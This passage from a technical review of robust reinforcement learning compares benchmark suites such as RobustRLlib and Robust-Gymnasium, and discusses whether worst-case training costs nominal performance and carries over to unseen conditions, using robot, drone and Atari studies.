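Glossop and colleagues also trained policies with random noise, since practice might teach them to handle it. PPO and RAP nearly always did best after training without noise, even when the test was noisy. Training with noisy readings reduced the return to nearly zero. For PPO with disturbed dynamics, extending training from 1 million steps to 2 million made the policies trained with noise worse. Random noise at every step differs from domain randomisation, which keeps the physics fixed within an episode. PPO with domain randomisation was the best method overall on the cart, but on the drone its training stalled and it lost most of this advantage.

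The study tested small machines and no walking robots, but its results show that a robust training objective does not guarantee a more robust controller, even on a task as simple as balancing a pole.

### From RRLS to OmniPiano

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines robust reinforcement learning by its worst-case performance and follows the theory of robust MDPs more closely than the other suites. It has six simulated robots, each with two ready-made uncertainty sets, one of external forces and one of physical parameters. An adversary can choose a model from the set while the policy trains. The suite includes only methods that can sample from the whole set. Zouitine and colleagues leave out methods that learn from the nominal model alone, such as those based on the dual formulas for KL and chi-square sets, because they consider these methods mathematically better founded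 but weaker in performance. The suite therefore doesn't test that judgement.

ODRL, also from 2024, covers transfer between systems with different dynamics. Chen and colleagues list no robust algorithms among its tests.

Robust-Gymnasium (2025) is much broader, with over sixty tasks, including some with robot arms, humanoids, safety limits or teams of robots. Users can disturb the readings, rewards, commands or environment, alone or together, at every step or only occasionally. In one task, a second robot arm gets in the way of the first. A large language model can also serve as the adversary. It receives the task description, current state and reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on. On a four-legged robot, this lowered PPO's return more than random noise from the same range did.

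Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in most of the methods they tested. OMPO, which was designed for changing dynamics, lost much of its return when gravity and wind varied or the robot's body changed shape. RSC did better than ATLA on tasks where two features of the scene changed together, such as an object's position and colour. RSC alters its training data so that the policy does not rely on such correlations. One algorithm with safety limits did better with disturbances than without them. But Gu and colleagues used in-training tests for the robust and safe methods, so these results show how well the algorithms learn under disturbance, not how well a trained policy handles a new one.

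RoAd-RL (June 2026) covers only attacks on observations and tests defences that engineers can add to a trained policy without retraining it. Mohan and colleagues tried 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence, with 600 episodes for each. They averaged each result over five attack sizes from 0 to 0.05, so the score also includes any harm a defence does when there is no attack. The next table gives some results for two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC.

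| Task, algorithm and attack | No defence | Averaging the last three readings | Rounding the readings | Replacing suspicious readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, one-step attack | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC, ten-step attack | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, one-step attack | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, ten-step attack | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

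Several defences did more harm than the attacks. Averaging nearly halved the score of the SAC driving policy, which the attacks had not affected, although Mohan and colleagues' abstract describes averaging as consistently strong. Averaging gives a policy slightly outdated information, which may matter more on a highway. PPO scored exactly 1.000 on the highway under every attack and defence, which suggests that this policy hardly uses its readings. The attacks target the policy without accounting for the defence, so they are easier to defend against than a determined opponent would be.

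OmniPiano (November 2026) has up to five robot hands and 111 motor commands per step. Xu and colleagues tested PPO with disturbances to its commands, readings and rewards, and to gravity, key friction and the hands' starting position. Disturbed commands and starting positions did the most damage, and gravity and friction generally the least. This ranking depends on the sizes of the disturbances they chose. The largest change in gravity was 1.5 m/s², about 15%, while the largest offset of a hand was 50 mm, roughly the width of two white keys. PPO's return fell further as they combined more disturbances. OmniPiano covers safety limits in a separate set of tasks, so the published tests do not show whether a policy still meets its limits when conditions change.

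The table compares the eight suites. Most of the counts come from Chen and colleagues, whose own suite is RobustRLlib.

| Suite | Where the shifts enter | Combined shifts | Robust methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL Suite, 2020 | Three parts of the decision process, timing | Yes | 0 |
| safe-control-gym, 2022 | Observations, actions, dynamics | Yes | 5, by Glossop and colleagues |
| RRLS, 2024 | Physical parameters, forces | Partly | 4 |
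| ODRL, 2024 | Dynamics | No | 0 |
| Robust-Gymnasium, 2025 | Observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, appearance or goal | Yes | 4 |
| RoAd-RL, June 2026 | Observations | No | 0 (defences only) |
| RobustRLlib, October 2026 | All of these, and timing | Yes | 17 |
| OmniPiano, November 2026 | Observations, actions, dynamics, rewards | Yes | 4 |

### Suites built for generalisation

Researchers who study generalisation have their own suites, including Procgen, which consists of video games, and CARL, which adds adjustable contexts, such as gravity or pole length, to familiar control tasks. They usually report a policy's average return over contexts it did not train on.

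Neither suite focuses on adversaries, delayed commands or cost budgets. Procgen also has no measure of how far a new level lies from the training levels, so researchers cannot plot performance against the size of the shift. CARL allows this because contexts such as gravity and length are numerical. But its contexts mostly affect the dynamics, so a good result on CARL is not evidence that a policy can cope with a faulty sensor.

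### What RobustRLlib found

RobustRLlib contains 17 robust algorithms, two of which also handle safety limits, and six standard ones for comparison. Its main experiment covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones. Some learn online, by practising in a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed record of about a million steps. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, then ran each finished policy for 20 episodes per condition. There were 110 conditions for the online algorithms and 110 for the offline ones, on tasks that involve walking, handling objects, navigating a maze and driving. Another 44 tests of single shifts and nine that include combined shifts bring the total to 273.

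The 220 main conditions change one quantity at a time, at four levels. For the walking robots, gravity, body shape and motor strength differ from normal by 10% at the first level and 40% at the fourth. The robust algorithms scored higher on average than the others at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the first level to 5.1 at the fourth, and both groups' scores fell.

Some robust methods build on stronger standard algorithms than others, so this lead does not isolate the effect of robust training. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared ten of the 14 robust methods with the algorithm each was built on.

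| Type of method | Methods with a matched baseline | Gain over that baseline | Gain over all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the policy learns (e.g. ATLA) | 3 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Online, changes the simulator (e.g. domain randomisation) | 2 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes how the policy learns | 1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | 1 | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, trains on predicted futures | 3 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

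The three methods in the last row all build on a standard algorithm called IQL, and most of their 9.8-point lead disappears when they are compared with IQL itself. The 95% intervals for the last two rows include zero, so these methods may add nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset may contain too few of the situations that a shift produces. Offline algorithms also tend to avoid actions that are rare in the data, which may leave a robust method less to improve.

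Even the matched comparisons differ in training length. ATLA and its variant with a sensitivity penalty trained for about 5 million steps, while their baseline, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues took these budgets from the original ATLA paper, but some of the gain over PPO may come from the extra training.

The robust group's overall lead may also reflect which algorithms were compared. Four of the six standard algorithms learn offline, compared with eight of the 14 robust ones, and the offline algorithms face partly different tasks. If offline scores are generally lower, the robust group could lead even if robust training had no effect.

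### Single and compound shifts

Chen and colleagues ran 22 tests on the hopper with both online and offline algorithms to find out which shifts each method handles best. Among the online methods, domain randomisation with SAC did best against changed dynamics and against late commands, which it was not designed for. ATLA with the sensitivity penalty did best against false readings, which it was designed for, and against disturbed commands. The best offline method varied with the type of shift.

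Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict its strengths. The two leading online methods did well on the type of shift they target, but each also did well on a second type. RARL also targets changed dynamics but did not lead on that type of shift. All of these tests use the same one-legged robot, so the ranking may differ on other robots.

Compound shifts were tested only on the strongest online method, ATLA with the penalty, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which smooths the policy and its value estimates. The hopper test combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with shoves to the torso, noise in the commands and command delays of 8 to 16 milliseconds. The other test, in which a robot arm pushes an object, combined changes in the physics, the sensor noise and the time between decisions with a goal moved by 25 centimetres. Under the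 combined changes, both methods fell below half of their normal score, a larger drop than any one kind of change caused alone. Of the individual kinds, changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delayed commands alone cut the hopper's score by about two thirds, and the moved goal alone cut the arm's score by a quarter.

The arm's links could weigh anything from 3% of their normal mass to 32 times that mass, so a large loss is not surprising. The hopper's result is more worrying because its ranges were much closer to normal, with masses between 81% and 117% of their usual values. Combined changes are not always more harmful than single ones. Glossop and colleagues found that most controllers tracked the target more accurately when the pole's length and mass changed by similar factors than when only one of them changed.

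### Humanoid, drawer and camera-guided robot

Chen and colleagues also ran five algorithms on two more realistic simulated robots, with three seeds instead of five. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns kept the robot upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

In the other task, opening a drawer, domain randomisation and SPiDR both had a success rate of 99.6% across 14 changed conditions. Only the safety results separated them, with SPiDR safe in 84% of episodes and domain randomisation in 0%. An episode counted as a success if the drawer opened by more than 30 centimetres, and as safe if the total cost for straining the joints stayed below 20.

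The last robot used a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Chen and colleagues adapted one such model, π0.5, to a task in which two arms insert a battery into a computer mouse. The adapted model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. Changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blur did but had almost no effect on performance, so the size of a change to an image poorly predicts the harm it does.

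The score for this robot measures how closely its joints follow a recorded demonstration. It does not measure how often the robot got the battery into the mouse, and a small position error could be enough to miss the slot.

### Weaknesses in RobustRLlib's design

RobustRLlib ranks methods by their average results over conditions, quantities and tasks, although several of its algorithms, including RARL and ATLA, train for the worst case. The rankings can therefore understate how well these algorithms handle the worst case. The appendix gives results for each condition, but the main rankings do not use the lowest of them.

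The smallest shifts also favour domain randomisation. For the three walking robots, its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values, and the first level of the test uses exactly 0.9 and 1.1. Larger shifts go beyond this range but change the same three quantities. This advantage applies to only one of the 14 methods, so it can explain only a small part of the 10.3-point lead, but it matters for claims about domain randomisation itself.

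Laixi Shi is an author of both RobustRLlib and SPiDR, the method that performed best on the drawer task. Shi also worked on both Robust-Gymnasium and RSC, which did well on that suite. Such overlaps are common in a small field, and other groups can repeat the tests because the code is public.

The choice of baselines is a more specific concern. Domain randomisation and ATLA were trained with varied physics but no cost signal. Chen and colleagues adapted RAMU to PPO and trained it with a cost signal, but only on the normal physics. Only SPiDR had both, so its 84% could come from its penalty on disagreement or simply from combining a cost budget with varied physics. Chen and colleagues did not include an ordinary constrained algorithm trained with domain randomisation, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

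## Does robustness cost performance in ordinary conditions?

On a dry floor the careful gait earns 6 and the fast gait earns 9. If nearly all customers have dry floors, the careful gait gives them a slower robot and protection they seldom need. Many researchers accept this loss as part of robustness, because a policy that has to be ready for bad conditions must give up some performance in good ones. Others think the loss is mostly avoidable. They attribute it to uncertainty sets that contain the wrong errors, and to policies that are cautious everywhere because they cannot detect which conditions they face.

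The nominal optimum is the policy with the highest return on the nominal model, so a robust policy can match it there but never beat it. Some policies that Pinto and colleagues trained against an adversary beat ordinarily trained policies in undisturbed tests, but only because ordinary training had not found the nominal optimum.

### When the loss is zero

The loss is zero if the policy with the best worst case is also optimal for the nominal model, which can happen even with a fairly large uncertainty set. In the total-variation example, where only the fast gait had a radius, that gait's worst-case value falls as soon as the radius rises above zero. But the robot keeps walking fast and earning 9 on dry floors until the radius reaches 0.3. Beyond that, a worst-case planner switches to the careful gait, and the loss jumps from 0 to 3.

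A lower worst-case value does not prove that a policy performs worse in ordinary conditions. In a maze experiment in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, the gap between the robust and ordinary values grew with the radius of the uncertainty set, but we cannot tell from this gap at which radius the policy itself changed.

Part of a loss can also come from choosing carelessly among equally robust policies. Suppose a third, brisk gait earns 7 on dry floors and 6 on wet ones. Its worst case equals the careful gait's, so a worst-case planner may pick either, although the brisk gait is better on dry floors and no worse on wet ones. Grand-Clément's lecture notes point out that a policy with the best worst case need not be Pareto optimal, meaning another policy may do at least as well on every model and better on some. At least one policy with the best worst case is always Pareto optimal,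 so a designer can avoid this part of the loss by choosing one.

### The exchange rate between ordinary and worst-case return

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed computing all the efficient compromises between nominal and worst-case return, so that the designer can choose among them. Their method works when only the rewards are uncertain. If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the best compromise may depend on the whole history, so finding it is intractable in general. Intuitively, maximising a weighted sum of the two returns is like planning under two hypotheses, the nominal model and the worst one, with everything the robot has experienced as evidence about which holds. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, also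 consider the average and best cases, because hedging against an unlikely worst case can reduce return in other cases.

If the robot chooses at random between the two gaits, using the fast one in a fraction q of its crossings, its average return is 6 + 3q on dry floors and 6 − q on wet ones. Each point of worst-case return that the designer gives up therefore adds three points to the return in ordinary conditions.

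| Plan | Dry floor (nominal) | Worst case over dry and wet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 9 | 5 |
| Careful gait | 6 | 6 |
| Fast gait in one crossing out of ten, at random | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Test step, then choose | 8.9 | 5.9 |

The last two plans have the same worst case, but the robot that tests the floor earns 2.6 more when the floor is dry. Most of the careful gait's loss therefore comes from not knowing the floor's condition, as the second camp claims. But a strict worst-case planner rules out the test, so the designer has to accept a slightly lower worst case to get the higher earnings on a dry floor.

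### The errors that the set contains

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, compared s-rectangular uncertainty sets, in which errors are independent from state to state, with r-rectangular sets, in which errors come from a few shared factors. They tested both on deciding when to repair a machine that wears out and which drug dose to give a patient as their health changes. The table gives results for errors of up to 0.09 in each probability, scaled so that the optimal policy for the nominal model scores 100 on that model.

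| Problem and set | Worst case of the nominal optimum | Worst case of the robust policy | Nominal return of the robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, independent errors | 85.5 | 86.6 | 97.8 |
| Machine, shared factors | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Drug dose, independent errors | 31.5 | 38.7 | 89.6 |
| Drug dose, shared factors | 35.6 | 36.6 | 92.9 |

With shared factors, the robust repair policy was identical to the nominal optimum, so robustness made no difference to performance. With independent errors, the robust policy scored 2.2 points lower than the nominal optimum in ordinary conditions and 1.2 points higher in the worst case. It also did worse over 10,000 randomly drawn models with errors of up to 0.09, averaging 95.8 against 97.6 for the nominal optimum.

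This supports the view that a badly chosen set causes the loss. But shared factors do not always prevent it. In the drug example, the robust policy lost 7.1 points for a gain of 0.9. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang's later theorem also implies that a suitable rectangular set would have given the same robust policies as the shared factors. The loss depends on which errors the set contains, and a set can be less pessimistic without linking those errors across states.

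### GRAM: caution when the estimate is uncertain

In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024, in print 2026) built a controller for the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The controller is meant to be cautious only in unfamiliar conditions. They started from teacher-student training, in which a student network uses recent movement to estimate a teacher network's encoding of the context. An ordinary student gives a single estimate, however unfamiliar the movement. GRAM's student also receives random numbers, and it is trained to reproduce the teacher's encoding whatever those numbers are. Its estimates for different random numbers therefore agree when the movement resembles the training data, but they tend to spread out on unfamiliar movement, where training has not forced them to agree.

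At every step the student makes eight estimates from about the last third of a second. The program computes their mean μ and total variance v, and gives the policy

z = (1 − α) z_rob + α μ, where α = exp( −β max(v − δ, 0) )

Here z_rob is a fixed, all-zero code that stands for unfamiliar conditions. While v is below δ, α is 1 and the policy receives the ordinary estimate. As v rises above δ, α falls towards zero and the policy's input moves towards z_rob.

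After training, the engineers used new data from familiar conditions to choose δ so that v stays below it 90% of the time, and β so that α is 0.01 at the 99th percentile of v. If the 90th and 99th percentiles were 0.2 and 0.3, β would be about 46, and a variance of 0.25 would give α = 0.1. With these settings, the controller is more cautious than necessary in about a tenth of its steps, even in familiar conditions.

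The policy also has to learn what to do when it receives z_rob. During training, some of the simulated robots receive the true encoding and walk undisturbed. The others receive z_rob, and a learned adversary pushes them 5% of the time. The robots swap roles after each round, so one episode can include both conditions.

Queeney and colleagues trained every method in simulation on flat, solid ground, with up to 3 kg of extra mass. The "near" tests used a 6 kg load, a 5° slope, ground with 5 cm bumps or a locked hip joint. The "far" tests used a 9 kg load, a 10° slope, 10 cm bumps or a locked joint chosen at random. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how well the robot followed speed commands.

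| Training method | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (teacher-student) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Robust (adversary) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM's training without the fallback on z_rob | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Robust training lowered performance in familiar conditions by 0.07 compared with adaptive training. GRAM lowered it by only 0.02 and kept nearly all of robust training's benefit in far conditions, so most of the loss was avoidable here.

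The last two rows suggest that most of GRAM's advantage comes from training one network on both kinds of experience, and much less from measuring uncertainty during use. With the same training but no fallback, it did 0.01 better in familiar and near conditions and only 0.03 worse in far ones. The version with a switch also detected unfamiliar conditions, but it did no better than plain adaptive training.

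### The 105 hardware trials

Queeney and colleagues then ran three of the methods on the real robot, which had to walk six metres. They tested each method five times in each of seven conditions, for 105 trials in all. Every trial in the four moderate conditions succeeded, so they compared the methods' times in those conditions.

| Condition | GRAM | Robust | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | 7.95 s | 8.07 s | 8.62 s |
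| Average of the four moderate conditions | 8.17 s | 8.71 s | 9.38 s |
| 9 kg load | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All three hard conditions | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The adaptive policy had the best score in familiar simulations but was the slowest on an ordinary real floor. No policy can outperform the nominal optimum in the simulator, but a real robot on an ordinary floor already differs a little from its simulated version. Some robustness can therefore improve performance even in ordinary conditions.

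Caution still hurt performance on the hard tasks. The robust policy had learned a wide gait, and it failed when that gait got the robot stuck. GRAM had three more successes than the robust policy, which could easily be chance, but the adaptive policy's shortfall of ten successes is too large to plausibly be chance.

### How a wider training range reversed the order

In the GRAM paper, Queeney and colleagues compared robust and adaptive policies on a simulated robot carrying a 9 kg load. At first, the policies had trained with only up to 3 kg of extra mass, and the robust policy beat the adaptive one. After they retrained all the methods with up to 9 kg, the adaptive policy performed best and the robust policy was too conservative. GRAM performed about as well as the better of the two in both cases.

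Only the training range changed between runs of the 9 kg test. Whether robust training reduces performance therefore depends on which conditions the designer simulates. If the designer expects heavy loads, it is better to include them in training and let the robot adapt. The adversary helps when the designer has overlooked them. The comparison covers one load in simulation and does not show whether the wider range made the robot worse at walking without a load.

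### What a small radius costs

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, varied the robustness radius in a simulated game where four players each choose a safe or a risky action. If all four take the risk, they fall into a trap with probability 0.6 and otherwise earn a high reward. A shift of 0.4 raises that probability to 1.

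| Radius during training | Average return, no shift | Average return, shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

A radius of 0.1 lowers performance by 0.017 in ordinary conditions and raises it by 0.177 under the shift, so it improves average performance if the shift occurs more than about 9% of the time. Larger radii lower ordinary performance only slightly more, but radii above 0.2 add little benefit under the shift. The measured losses are uncertain because the results without robustness have a standard deviation of 0.44, more than ten times the loss at any radius. The shift is also extreme, since it makes the trap certain when all players take the risk.

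Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, tested a pendulum whose motor sometimes turns the wrong way. They trained with a reversal probability of 0.10 and a chi-square uncertainty set that allowed probabilities up to 0.25. Robust and ordinary policies differed little at probabilities of 0 and 0.05. Above 0.05, the robust policy's advantage grew with the reversal probability, reaching about 129 points of return at 0.25 (95% interval 95 to 164).

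Mandal and colleagues did find a loss in a small grid world with a cliff. The robust policy kept further from the cliff than the ordinary one, and it performed worse near the training conditions but better when the agent's moves went wrong more often. The agent stored its values in a table and could get close to the exact optimum, so the loss was easy to see. The pendulum policies were neural networks, and errors in their training may have hidden a small loss.

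The averages in RobustRLlib also suggest that robustness does not greatly reduce performance in ordinary conditions. If it did, the robust methods' lead should be smallest under the mildest shifts, but Chen and colleagues found it largest there. However, the two groups of methods also differed in ways other than robustness.

### How designers choose the radius

With recorded data, a designer can choose a radius for which the uncertainty set contains the true model with 95% confidence. But 95% is only a convention, and *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) instead evaluates each radius by the policies it leads to. For each radius, the designer assumes a true model, samples data from it, builds an uncertainty set from that data and solves for the robust policy. Repeating this for many possible true models shows how well each radius performs, and the designer can then pick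 the radius with, for example, the lowest worst-case regret.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses several nested uncertainty sets with different confidence levels, so the designer doesn't have to choose just one. Suppose the designer is 50% sure that the fast gait's fall probability is at most 0.15, and certain that it is at most 0.3. In the worst case, the fall probability is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.3, and the fast gait is worth 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.75, compared with 7 using the larger set alone.

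A designer can also choose the radius by validation, trying several values on data not used in training. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this for a purchasing problem. A robust solution comes with a predicted worst-case loss, and the paper selects a radius for which the actual average loss does not exceed that prediction in at least 90% of held-out batches. A robot's engineers could do the same with batches of recorded crossings, but if all the recordings come from dry floors, the chosen radius will be suitable only for dry floors.

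The third option is to decide how much ordinary performance to give up. If the designer accepts a loss of 0.6 on dry floors, the robot can walk fast in 80% of crossings, which gives a return of 8.4 on dry floors and 5.2 on wet ones. This loss is easy to check because measuring it requires only ordinary conditions.

Andam and colleagues instead set their tolerance as a limit on the loss under attack, but when selecting policies to compare, they started with ordinary performance. From many training runs, they picked policies with good undisturbed returns, removed those that did badly against 40 adversaries, and reported the one that held up best in the full test. On the HalfCheetah robot, one of their methods with a learned penalty weight returned 5,335 without disturbances and 4,670 in the worst case. A related method with fixed weights returned 4,786 and 4,397. Since the first method was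 better in both conditions, part of the performance loss that seemed to come from robustness was probably due to poor tuning.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies separates the possible causes of a performance loss. To do so, an experiment would need to train all its policies with the same algorithm, network size and amount of simulation, while varying the width of the training range, the objective (average or worst case) and whether the policy has memory. It would also need to compare these policies with a specialist trained only in ordinary conditions and a policy that receives the true context.

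The engineers would then compare all the policies in ordinary conditions, both in the simulator and on the machine. If the policy that receives the context does worse than the specialist in the simulator, the problem lies in the network or its training, because a policy that knows the context should be able to behave as the specialist does. If a policy with memory does worse than the one that receives the context, the difference is the performance lost to identifying the conditions. Any further gap between policies trained for average and worst-case performance, both with memory and the same training range, is due to caution itself. Researchers who think caution always reduces ordinary performance should expect that gap to remain large, while those who disagree should expect it to nearly disappear.

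With the spread that Ghosh, Atia and Wang observed, reliably detecting a loss of 0.03 would take roughly 2,000 independent trials of each method, far more than is usual.

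## Does robustness carry over to conditions not trained for?

A designer can test a robot on wet floors and with heavy packs, but customers will use it in conditions that nobody tested. Some researchers expect worst-case training to help there too, because a policy that withstands a strong adversary should also withstand milder, unforeseen disturbances. Others hold that such training protects only against the disturbance it used, and sometimes reduces protection against others. A third group expects broad pretraining to make the question irrelevant, because enough varied training data will include something similar to almost any new condition.

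### The careful gait outside its uncertainty set

A worst-case planner picks the careful gait for dry and wet floors, but on foam that gait gets a reward of 1 and the fast gait gets 4. The planner's choice was correct for dry and wet floors, but its calculation did not include foam.

Now suppose a customer's floor is wetter than any in the set, so that the fast gait leads to a fall 60% of the time and earns 4. If the careful gait still never slips, it earns 6, and its advantage is larger than on the wet floor in the set. The wetter floor and the foam are both outside the set, but the advantage carries over to the wetter floor because short, low steps still prevent slipping there, while on foam the same steps get the robot stuck.

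Very small departures from the set matter less. If a crossing earns between 0 and 10, and the real outcome probabilities are within a total-variation distance of 0.05 of some model in the set, a gait's average return differs from its average return in that model by at most 0.5. Foam is much further from the set, since every model in the set assigns zero probability to getting stuck.

### From forces to masses

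The best evidence that robustness carries over to new conditions comes from changes in a machine's physics. Nakanishi and colleagues say that methods such as RARL improve generalisation to changed friction or mass, as well as robustness to the adversary itself. In the GRAM experiments, training a simulated robot on flat ground while an adversary pushed it also improved its walking on steep slopes and with heavy loads.

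Lee and Lee trained their controller against a ratio-based adversary that could only apply forces. They then varied the masses of the pendulums, which had stayed fixed in training. On the double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of all the methods compared in eight of nine combinations of masses. Its advantage was less clear on the easier single pendulum.

This fits the idea behind RARL that a modelling error acts like an extra force, so training against the adversary's forces had in effect prepared the controller for the new masses. The result doesn't show whether the same controller would cope with a delayed command or a faulty sensor.

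### What ordinary algorithms achieved in 2018

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with versions that added one of two specialised methods, EPOpt or RL², and the results for the specialised methods were discouraging. EPOpt approximates a worst-case objective by training only on the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes, so that it can adapt to the system it faces.

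The experiment used six simulated tasks, each with three versions. One version kept the physics fixed, another drew parameters such as mass and friction from a moderate range, and the extreme version drew every parameter from just outside that range. The table gives average success rates. For each algorithm without RL², it shows the result for the better of two network types, except that EPOpt-A2C uses the same type as EPOpt-PPO.

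| Algorithm | Fixed physics | Inside the training range | Outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt-A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL²-A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL²-PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. But most of the specialised versions had failed to learn the task even with fixed physics, so their low scores when the physics varied are weak evidence about generalisation. EPOpt-PPO did learn, and it beat PPO inside and outside the training range. Its gains came on the three tasks with continuous actions, and it did worse on the other three.

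The last column is also a poor test of EPOpt because it is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from policies trained with fixed physics. When the physics is fixed, EPOpt cannot select difficult environments, only episodes that happened to go badly.

The finding is still a good reason to include an ordinary algorithm trained on varied physics in any comparison, but later results weaken it as a general claim. Policies that estimate their context from recent movement now train reliably, and the one Kumar and colleagues trained for a four-legged robot outperformed plain domain randomisation in tests slightly beyond its training range.

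### From strong disturbances to weak ones

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy trained against large disturbances often doesn't handle small ones of the same kind. They took a trained policy for the simulated HalfCheetah robot and trained it further against an adversary that altered its sensor readings. When the alterations were always the same size, the policy did well at about that size but lost much of its robustness when they were much larger or much smaller.

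Drawing the size at random during training gave policies that coped with a wider range. Schott and colleagues did better still by adapting the size to the situation. Their rule requires that, after an attack, a fraction α of the gap between the undisturbed and the worst-case return remains achievable:

return still achievable ≥ worst case + α × (undisturbed return − worst case)

If the undisturbed return is 9, the worst case is 5 and α = 0.6, the attack must still allow a return of 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.4. A network predicts the return for each size of attack, and the algorithm finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that satisfies this rule. It then draws the actual size at random, so most attacks stay below this limit and a few exceed it. The adversary can therefore make large changes where the robot has time to recover, but only small ones where a mistake would end the run.

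The policy trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward than the random-size policies at every size of attack tested, and without any attack. The study used one robot and three training runs per setting, and covered only false readings. It shows that varied training helps a policy cope with disturbances of other sizes, but does not show whether it helps with other kinds.

A lunar landing experiment gave a similar result. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated lander with random disturbances (an outside force, misaligned thrust and an inefficient engine). They then let an adversary vary the same three quantities within the same limits. The adversary found smoothly changing sequences that made the lander miss its target by much more, so robustness to random disturbances had not carried over to coordinated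 ones.

Further training against the adversary improved landings under strong disturbances but made them less precise under weak ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call this partial specialisation and suggest mixing undisturbed, random and adversarial episodes. Their results are preliminary. The policy also received the disturbance values as inputs, whereas a real lander would have to estimate them.

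### Natural image changes in Atari games

The claim that adversarial training can make a policy more fragile owes much to Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. The study used policies that play Atari video games from the screen image. Korkmaz altered the image in six ways that need no knowledge of the policy: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a small rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a slight change of perspective. The measure of harm was

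impact = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

In five games, these simple changes did about as much damage to ordinary policies as computed attacks did. Korkmaz then tested two kinds of adversarially trained policy on two of the games, BankHeist and Pong. One kind used the Atari version of the sensitivity penalty, and the other used Radial. These are the impacts on BankHeist:

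| Image change | Ordinary policy | Sensitivity penalty | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Rotation by 1.4° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift by one pixel each way | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures do not support the main finding that adversarially trained policies are less robust. Nearly every policy collapsed, so ranking them is impossible, and the clearest difference favours the sensitivity penalty. Korkmaz's stronger evidence comes from varying the size of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value, a mild brightening, barely affected the ordinary policy but made the adversarially trained one collapse.

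Korkmaz explains this by the scale of the patterns in the image. Computed attacks add fine detail, so training against them may teach a policy to resist fine detail while leaving it exposed to changes over broad areas, such as brightness. The sensitivity penalty's success against blur fits this explanation, but its failure against compression artefacts does not, since both affect fine detail.

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) looked for the image changes that a policy's choice of action is most sensitive to. Robust training had replaced these sensitivities with different ones, which fluctuated more over time. This supports the idea that protecting against one disturbance can create a weakness elsewhere, though the evidence comes from the same researcher and again from Atari games.

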